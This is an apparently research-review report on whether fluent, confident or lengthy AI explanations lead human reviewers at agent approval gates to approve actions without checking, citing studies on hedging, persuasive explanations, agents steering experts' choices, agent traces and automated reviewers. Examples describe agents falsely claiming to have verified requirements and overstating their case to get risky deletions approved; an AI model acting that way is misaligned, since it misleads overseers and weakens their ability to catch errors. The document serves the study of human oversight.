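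A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent's earlier messages. If the agent mentioned newer copies in its plan, the idea will come to mind quickly when the reviewer considers the deletion an hour later. The reviewer may then feel that they know this about the server, even though their only source is the agent.

Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, tested how a polished presentation affects students' judgments of their own learning. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one video the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly, and in the other the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember 48% of the content but remembered 26%. Those who saw the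 halting version were almost correct, expecting to remember 25% and remembering 22%.

A second experiment gives less support to the case against fluency. After the video, students received the script and could study it for as long as they liked. Those who had seen the smooth lecture did not study for significantly less time, so feeling that they have learned a lot evidently does not always make people stop studying sooner.

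Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, examined how people's certainty about an answer relates to how much they check it. They asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on reasoning problems and rate how right it felt. People could then take as long as they wanted to reconsider. They spent longer rethinking and changed their answer more often when this "feeling of rightness" was weaker. The feeling was stronger for answers that had come quickly.

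Of the three studies, this one is the most directly relevant to approval gates because Thompson and colleagues recorded whether people thought again, which a confidence rating or a prediction about memory doesn't show. A reviewer faces much the same choice between approving on first impression and going back to read the command.

However, the researchers only measured how right an answer felt and did not manipulate it, so a hard problem might have caused both the doubt and the extra thinking. The study also concerned how easily people produced an answer, not how easily they read the problem. In a 2013 follow-up, Thompson and colleagues varied the two separately. Quick answers again felt more right. Making the problems harder to read slowed people's reading but did not change how right their answers felt. This evidence suggests that a readable explanation would discourage second thoughts only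 if it made "approve" come to mind as the obvious answer. A sentence that supplies the conclusion might do that, but being easy to read probably would not.

### Confident wording

Studies of AI-written text usually change how confident it sounds, how long it is, or whether it gives reasons at all. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied how confident the text sounded. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could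 have been due to chance.

The agent's "I think newer copies exist" is a first-person hedge, so replacing it with "I am certain" might remove some of the reviewer's protection. But a hedge helps the reviewer choose which requests to check only if the agent hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it writes "I think" in every request, reviewers may become more suspicious of every request, which lowers the criterion (c) without changing sensitivity (d′).

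Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested informative hedges in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People who read models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match each model's internal estimate of its chance of being right, people's confidence moved closer to the models' real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company could copy this only if its agent's internal estimates were reliable for the claim in question. A model can draw on a large body of text to estimate whether a trivia answer is right, but an agent may have no basis for estimating whether a particular server holds newer backups unless it has checked.

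*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing style alone. In it, 320 people used a short table of facts to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest got one in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations in the three styles were similar in length and reading level.

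The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more and be right less often, but neither happened. People followed the model significantly more with a neutral explanation than with the model's prediction alone. More persuasive explanations did not raise this further, and the effect seemed to taper off with the most persuasive text. Accuracy and the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy were about the same in all four groups.

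People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations, even the neutral one, weakened this discernment. They increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People also took longest to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation, timed from when the whole text had appeared. This counts against the idea that confident prose cuts deliberation short, but readers may have paused because the exaggerated and manipulative language struck them as odd.

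Two features of the experiment would tend to protect people more than an approval gate does. Participants learned after every judgment whether they had been right, so they could notice if a persuasive style was misleading them. That style also resembled an advertisement's, while an agent that overstates its case is more likely to do so in one calm sentence about backups.

### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answer even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. The padded version of the backup explanation could have a similar effect.

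Models may have learned to write at length because people like it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations and that developers often train models on people's preferences. Length and persuasiveness are hard to separate. Marusich and colleagues cite work in which asking a model to write more persuasively changed how much it wrote, and limiting the length could make the text less persuasive.

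A larger preregistered experiment, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), had 752 people act as hiring managers. They saw either none of an AI system's reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the system, but they made less use of knowledge that only they had. This matters when people approve an agent's actions, because a reviewer may know things that aren't in any log. For example, an agent trying to free disk space can't tell from the disk that an auditor asked for the 2023 files yesterday, and a reviewer absorbed in its sensible explanation might not think of it either.

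Longer explanations aren't always more convincing. In the study of BDI agents, full explanations lowered trust. Many people also stop reading a long text partway through. A reviewer with a few seconds to answer a prompt may gain no confidence from a paragraph they skip, or may take its length as a sign that the agent has been thorough.

### Reasons of any kind

Some of the certainty people show after reading an explanation may come from the advice itself. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports a study in which access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, which implies that much of the advice was wrong. The study compared having advice with not having it, so it does not show that fluent or confident wording made the difference. An agent that requests approval for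 an action is already advising that the action is a good idea, even if it gives no explanation.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues varied the answer's correctness and its explanation independently. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and showed them answers from an invented AI system called Theta. The answers were right half the time, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations. The last two columns of the table are averages over right and wrong answers.

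| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence (1 to 7) | Would ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.7 | 68% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.4 | 28% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.5 | 41% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 | 19% |

People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. In one of the clearest cases in research on AI text of certainty rising with little gain in accuracy, explanations raised confidence from 5.1 to 5.5, averaged over all conditions, while accuracy went from 48.6% to 49.6%.

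The experiment's closest measure of checking was whether people wanted to ask a follow-up question. When answers had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who did to 28%, whether Theta was right (from 71%) or wrong (from 65%). People did not spend less time on questions with an explanation, but some of that time may have gone to reading the extra text.

Some of the effect may come from people distrusting answers given without an explanation. In comments, 28 people wrote that they went against Theta because it gave none. If reviewers react the same way, removing explanations from an approval gate could raise both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, because an unexplained request looks equally suspicious whether or not it is dangerous.

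Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it didn't, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but hardly made people more suspicious than having no explanation did.

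The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the three questions might have been easier to get right for other reasons. But the finding agrees with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a route drawn through a wall revealed the error. At an approval gate, the most useful contradiction is often between the explanation and the command. This is harder to spot than a conflict between two numbers in the same paragraph, because one side of it is written in shell code.

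Explanations also sway experts in training, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At that rate, explanations would improve overall accuracy unless they lowered it by more than 17 points on the wrong cases. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the 6.3-point gain would outweigh the loss even if students caught none of the AI's errors. The same could happen when people review an agent's requests, which are mostly safe.

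*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compared explanations with a model's estimated probability of being right. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the model's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only that probability. The paper's first version, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", said that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and reported that the differences in error correction across their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task and on the evidence people have for judging the output. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% would be important if a larger study confirmed it.

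### A field experiment on written reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written reasons in a setting much closer to ordinary work. They had 228 evaluators make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations, which were real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, a supporter of projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

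Evaluators with AI assistance were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's recommendation. Most of that increase seems to come from the recommendation itself rather than the written reasons for it. Okoone, a technology consultancy, summarises a newer version of the paper in which agreement was about 75% with or without written reasons, against 54% for evaluators who never saw the model's advice. The reasons made the most difference when the model recommended rejection. In those cases, evaluators who read them were more likely to reject proposals that a panel of four experts would have passed.

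The versions of the paper differ on whether the advice helped. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI assistance made better decisions than people working alone, and written reasons brought no further improvement. In the newer version, described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The researchers now argue that people relied on the reasons instead of checking independently, and so overrode the model less often when they should have. A still earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reported that reasons led to more scrutiny in some cases. In every version, recommendations with written reasons did no better than recommendations alone, and that finding deserves more trust than any explanation for it.

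Lane and colleagues link the effect to how persuasive and consistent the rationales were. But persuasiveness was not one of the three conditions, so a rationale might have seemed persuasive because the proposal had real weaknesses that were easy to describe.

In this experiment, written reasons had the most influence when they supported rejection. The researchers suggest that people give negative information more weight and find a rejection easier to justify when they are unsure. An agent's explanation nearly always supports approval, so its effect on reviewers could be smaller. However, rejecting a proposal was the easy option for the evaluators, while the easy option at an approval gate is usually to approve. If a written rationale mainly makes people feel justified in taking the easy option, it would push reviewers towards approval.

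### Explanations that made little difference

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no effect of explanations on reliance, confidence or trust. The researchers gave 208 people eight claims each, along with a model's verdict on whether the claim was true and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could click to open two evidence documents and had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The study is also in co-author Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

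One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage. In the table, "do more research" counts as a refusal, and d′ is a rough estimate calculated from the group averages.

| Explanation | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts used | d′ | Opened all the evidence |
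|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 72.8% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 39.5% | 76.1% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 32.1% | 71.4% | 1.03 | 55% |

Sensitivity was nearly identical in the three groups. The differences in how often people used wrong verdicts are small enough to be due to chance, but a modest effect is also possible. Each percentage is based on about 280 judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of at least four points.

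The last column shows that people with an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, even though they were no more confident. The explanation may have replaced some of the reading, whereas people who worry about fluent text assume that readers check less because they feel certain. Checking less did them little harm, perhaps because the researchers had edited the explanations to refer to the evidence, and people could compare the two. Several said they had spotted the model's errors by reading its explanation. An agent's account of its own actions might be a much worse substitute for reading the record of them.

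The null result also depends on how easy the evidence was to reach. Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none at all. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources were links to other websites, and 189 of 308 people never clicked one. Volunteers in early trials of Warren and colleagues' task focused so much on the evidence that the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make people consider the AI system. An approval gate that put the relevant log entries one click away in the same window would be closer to the conditions behind the null result than one that linked to a separate dashboard. Its reviewers would still have less patience than people paid to assess eight claims.

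*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the other null result. Thirty people judged plans that GPT-4o wrote for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong. On average, people judged 1.76 of two plans correctly with an explanation and 1.52 without one. Their trust in the planner did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

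Plans with reasons attached resemble what coding agents submit for approval, but here the researchers, not the agent, wrote the explanations. They stated in each one whether the plan worked and, if not, which step was at fault. People read this before judging the explained plans, but they judged the unexplained plans before learning whether those were correct. The explanations would therefore be expected to improve accuracy, yet surprisingly, people still misjudged about 12% of the plans after reading the correct verdict. There was also little reason to expect trust to rise, because people read in half the explanations that the planner had failed.

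In another condition of the same experiment, people could pick a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. Their trust averaged 4.45 out of 7, against 3.85 for the ordinary planner, but they judged fewer plans correctly (an average of 1.38 out of two). With 30 people, neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and check it less critically. Reviewers who reject an agent's plan and receive a new one could make the same assumption.

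### Whether any study varied fluency alone

None of the studies of AI text changed only how easy an explanation was to read. The table shows what the researchers changed on purpose and what else changed with it.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Liao and colleagues | A hedge before the answer | The expressed degree of certainty, by design |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Expressed confidence and length | Longer texts could also hold more detail |
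| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive style | Exaggeration in the strongest version |
| Kim and colleagues | Presence of an explanation and of sources | Length and information |
| Lane and colleagues | Presence of a written rationale | Length, information and persuasiveness |
| Warren and colleagues | What the explanation was about | Information, with length kept similar |
| Chen and colleagues | Presence of a hand-written explanation | A statement of whether the plan worked, and the timing of the decision |

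Marusich and colleagues kept reading level roughly constant, so their experiment tests the effect of assertive style but not of reading difficulty. The closest tests of reading difficulty are the studies of trivia sentences with simple and complex syntax and of plainer browser warnings. Both found little or no effect on what people believed or did. Carpenter and colleagues made a presentation smoother without changing its script, but the instructor's posture and eye contact also changed.

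The mixture of reasons, extra length and confident tone is not a serious problem for a company deciding whether to show an agent's reasons, because its reviewers would see all three together. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those reviewers would be more certain and ask fewer questions. A company deciding whether to make the reasons plainer or clumsier has much less evidence to guide it. Adding a contradiction, a hedge or a source changes what the reader knows, and that change, rather than fluency, could explain the effect.

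## Do these effects appear when people review agents?

Fluency and confident wording may have larger or smaller effects when people decide whether to approve an agent's action than when they rate a trivia statement or answer a quiz question. Across several experiments on people overseeing agents' work, researchers have varied which option the agent favoured, how its steps appeared on the screen, how visible its errors were and how much control people had. None of these experiments varied the readability of the agent's explanation alone, so they test only parts of the argument about fluency.

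### How a gate differs from a trivia experiment

Someone reviewing an agent's action can read the command and often open the folder it affects, while students judging whether Osorno is in Chile can't look it up. Being able to check should weaken any effect of fluency, since people seem to rely on how easy a statement is to process mainly when they don't know the answer. But a fluent explanation could also lead a reviewer to skip a check, which trivia experiments don't test.

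Trivia experiments usually mix statements that are easy to process with harder ones, whereas an agent writes all its requests in similarly polished prose. This uniformity should weaken the effect, because ease seems to influence people by contrast with harder text, and people can discount it when they know its source. Any remaining effect would make a reviewer more lenient (a higher c) towards both dangerous and safe requests.

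Approving a bad deletion also usually does far more damage than refusing a good one, whereas calling a false trivia statement true is no worse than calling a true one false. A reviewer who keeps this in mind should check more and refuse on less suspicion, which would weaken a fluency effect. However, reviewers often have to judge the stakes from the explanation itself. If the files to be deleted are described as "old backup files", a mistake seems minor, and a reviewer who believes the description has little reason to be careful.

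Finally, reviewers want the task finished, and approving an action gets the agent moving again, whereas participants in a trivia experiment gain nothing by answering "true". A readable explanation could give reviewers an excuse to approve, which would strengthen the effect. But if they are too impatient to read the explanation, its style can't matter. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing to get something done, and others put little effort into checking work that seemed unimportant.

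The direct effect of fluency on belief is probably smaller when people review agents' actions than in the laboratory. Fluent explanations could have a larger effect by leading reviewers to skip checks, but trivia experiments don't measure this.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who work with an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate the effects of a programme or treatment. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, and recommend either extending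 the programme to all farms or ending it.

Along the way, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- compare levels of productivity or changes over time
- cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weight farms by production or count each one equally

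In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. A hidden prompt told the agent to argue for its option honestly, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

Across the four choices, analysts picked the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent didn't, a gap of 72 percentage points. The table shows this alongside the trial's other main results.

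| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four method decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on a method decision | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, and chance could explain it. But the agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly chosen preferences on the method decisions predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An approval gate that covers only the last action in a chain has a similar weakness, as when the agent moved the backups before asking to delete the folder.

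When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This doesn't prove they had forgotten where the arguments came from, since Herdağdelen and colleagues had asked them to justify their decisions, and a good justification doesn't have to say who thought of it first. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

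It is harder to tell whether the agent persuaded analysts or they just went along with it. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone with no view of their own loses little by accepting one of two defensible options. But going along can't explain all the results, because analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

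The trial also cannot separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its choice of option. Every analyst worked with an agent that argued fluently, and no group saw the same preferences without arguments or in clumsier prose. A suggestion without arguments might have influenced the analysts nearly as much, as seems to have happened in Lane and colleagues' field experiment on early-stage innovations.

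Following the agent did not make the analysts wrong, since both options were reasonable. Relying on it seems to have helped with the parts of the job that had right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that serious flaws appeared in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial gives neither a catch rate nor a false refusal rate, because there was no wrong option to refuse. It is more informative about plans, which often involve choices between reasonable approaches, than about dangerous commands.

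The study has other limitations. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to favour an option, which an ordinary agent might do less forcefully. Without that instruction, however, the agent still favoured some options, picking the same five in 91% of runs.

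### Plans that seem plausible

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's work helps people recognise wrong plans. The study gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. Some people could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could intervene in each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

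Intervening in each action worked much like an approval gate. The agent showed its next action with the inputs filled in, and the person could let it proceed, send feedback or specify a different action. The researchers counted trust in a plan as well calibrated if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. They expected that taking part would make people more critical and therefore better calibrated.

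Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but it did not improve their calibration. It also took more mental effort, made some plans worse and left people less confident in their decisions. The drop in confidence matters for the case against fluency, which treats excessive certainty as the problem, because people became less certain without getting better at deciding which plans to trust.

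One possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is that the model's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't deliberately vary the plans' style or plausibility. People's reactions to risk are also hard to separate from their reactions to errors, because all three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones.

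### A clearer account of the agent's steps

Many agents produce a trace, a running account of their steps for people to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the trace of Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people found the existing trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large consequences. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the cart held only two. Another task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only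 three people noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how hard the errors were to find. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of them badly.

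For the third study, the researchers built a new display linking the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old trace for four and the new display for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Result | Old trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 73% | 77% |
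| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The clearer display therefore left the catch rate unchanged. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one. Critics of fluent explanations predict this rise in mistaken confidence, and it was the only difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. That interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

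Ease of reading is only one possible cause. The new display also had highlighted evidence, links to websites and green check marks beside completed requirements, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect may have raised people's confidence. The researchers prepared the check marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got one whenever the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This may be why the display did less to raise the catch rate than Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, which drew on a separate record of the agent's actions.

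Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the displays, because someone who finds the aquarium's prices independently doesn't depend on either display. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. If people checked less, the display might do more to improve or worsen their judgments.

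### Code that passed its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study of how people check an agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks. An agent wrote the code, which had to pass a set of automatic tests before the participant could hand it in. On two tasks the code was correct, on two it had an error that made the tests fail, and on two it had a defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

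In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far people got with the 71 silent defects that had usable results.

| Stage | Silent defects |
|---|---|
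| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other means, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Only six of the losses happened because people didn't check at all. In most of the others, people ran a test that couldn't have revealed the problem, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the person didn't recognize what it meant. Being able to check on the spot therefore helps less than it seems, because the reviewer has to know which check to make.

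Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

People who missed a silent defect were almost as confident as those who fixed one, so a company would learn very little about what its reviewers had missed by asking how sure they were. After the tasks, people rated how sure they were that the code met every requirement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had missed a silent defect averaged 4.12 in the first round of tasks and 3.94 in the second, compared with 4.30 and 4.22 for those who had fixed one. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

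The people who missed defects were, if anything, slightly less certain than those who fixed them. This is weak evidence against the premise that certainty makes people check less, because people rated their certainty at the end of each task. Someone who has just found and fixed an error has good reason to feel sure, so their rating can't show how certain they felt when they decided whether to look for one. Time on task has a similar problem. People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but part of that gap must be the time the repair took.

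The study gives better evidence about what makes people check code more closely. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the drop as suggestive. If the drop is real, a single success can restore a reviewer's trust, and most reviewers at an approval gate see long runs of successes.

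Success on silent defects also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen their results. Some concluded that the tasks contained traps. Reviewers at work seldom get that kind of feedback. The researchers did not vary how the agent described its code, and passing tests probably reassured participants more than its descriptions did. One participant said they had assumed the solution was correct when the tests passed.

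### Automated reviewers

A language model can also act as the reviewer. It doesn't get tired, so researchers can use it to test how a persuasive account affects a reviewer that reads everything. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. In one case, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the reviews on display always included one that exposed the error.

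The researchers varied the trace but kept the recommendation and the reviews the same. The reviewing model saw no trace, a short summary of four steps, or a longer account that went through each requirement. The longest version also explicitly claimed to have verified one particular requirement. That claim was false whenever the recommendation broke the requirement. The table gives the results pooled over the five models when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. A lower c again means the model was more ready to refuse.

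| Trace | Errors caught | Correct work refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer traces made the models more likely to reject correct work, which is the opposite of what people worry about with human reviewers. They did not lead the models to overlook errors they could otherwise detect. The models' sensitivity stayed about the same, while their criterion moved towards refusal.

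Most of the change came from three models with downloadable weights. One of them, Qwen3-Next, refused 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no trace and 96% when they came with the longest one. Refusals by two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because refusals stopped rising once the trace became detailed, even though the last version was longer.

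In about 60% of the mistaken refusals, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, this reason no longer appeared and refusals fell sharply. With the labels and the longest trace, Qwen3-Next refused 65% of correct recommendations. Longer traces still increased refusals in the same three models. Some of these models seem to have treated a claim as false if no review confirmed it.

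Whether such suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. With no trace, the models missed 1.4% of errors. The researchers calculate that if half of all requests are flawed, switching to the detailed account is worthwhile once a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a needless refusal. In the earlier example, only 50 of 1,000 requests were dangerous. Switching would then prevent fewer than one missed danger per 1,000 requests and add about 200 needless refusals, so a miss would have to be roughly 285 times as harmful.

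Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not test people on the same recommendations, and there are reasons to expect a different result. In the studies of AI text, explanations often made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models were also given the deciding evidence every time and told to check claims against it, whereas a person reviewing an agent's action may have to find that evidence first. Both sets of findings could hold if fluent text misleads people mainly in two situations that this experiment did not test: when they don't look at the record, and when the record doesn't contain the answer, as with the newer copies in the backup example.

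## Does making the reviewer work harder help?

If people approve dangerous actions because they don't look closely, a designer could try making approval harder. For several years, psychologists seemed to have found that they could make people think more carefully just by printing text in a hard-to-read font.

### Hard-to-read fonts and reasoning

The idea became famous through an experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Students who read the puzzles in clear black type got 1.90 of the three right on average. Those who read them in small, pale grey italics got 2.45 right, making half as many errors. Alter and colleagues proposed that people mistook the difficulty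 of reading for difficulty in the puzzles, and so thought harder. By the same logic, putting an agent's explanation in pale grey italics might prompt a reviewer to recheck the command.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more. The hard-to-read font significantly improved scores only in the original experiment. About 70% of the participants came from a single online study, but there was also no significant effect when each experiment counted equally.

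Alter and colleagues suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only people capable of solving the puzzles, since extra thought doesn't help anyone else. The pooled data don't support this. Yale students scored 2.16 with a normal font and 2.09 with a hard-to-read one. Meyer and colleagues also examined 2,145 people who solved all three puzzles after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these people had scored 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) later found no benefit either, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

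The original result came almost entirely from one puzzle, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. The groups did about equally well on the other two puzzles. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget puzzle, so the normal-font group's low score was probably due to chance. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if this group had performed like other Princeton students, the p value would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03.

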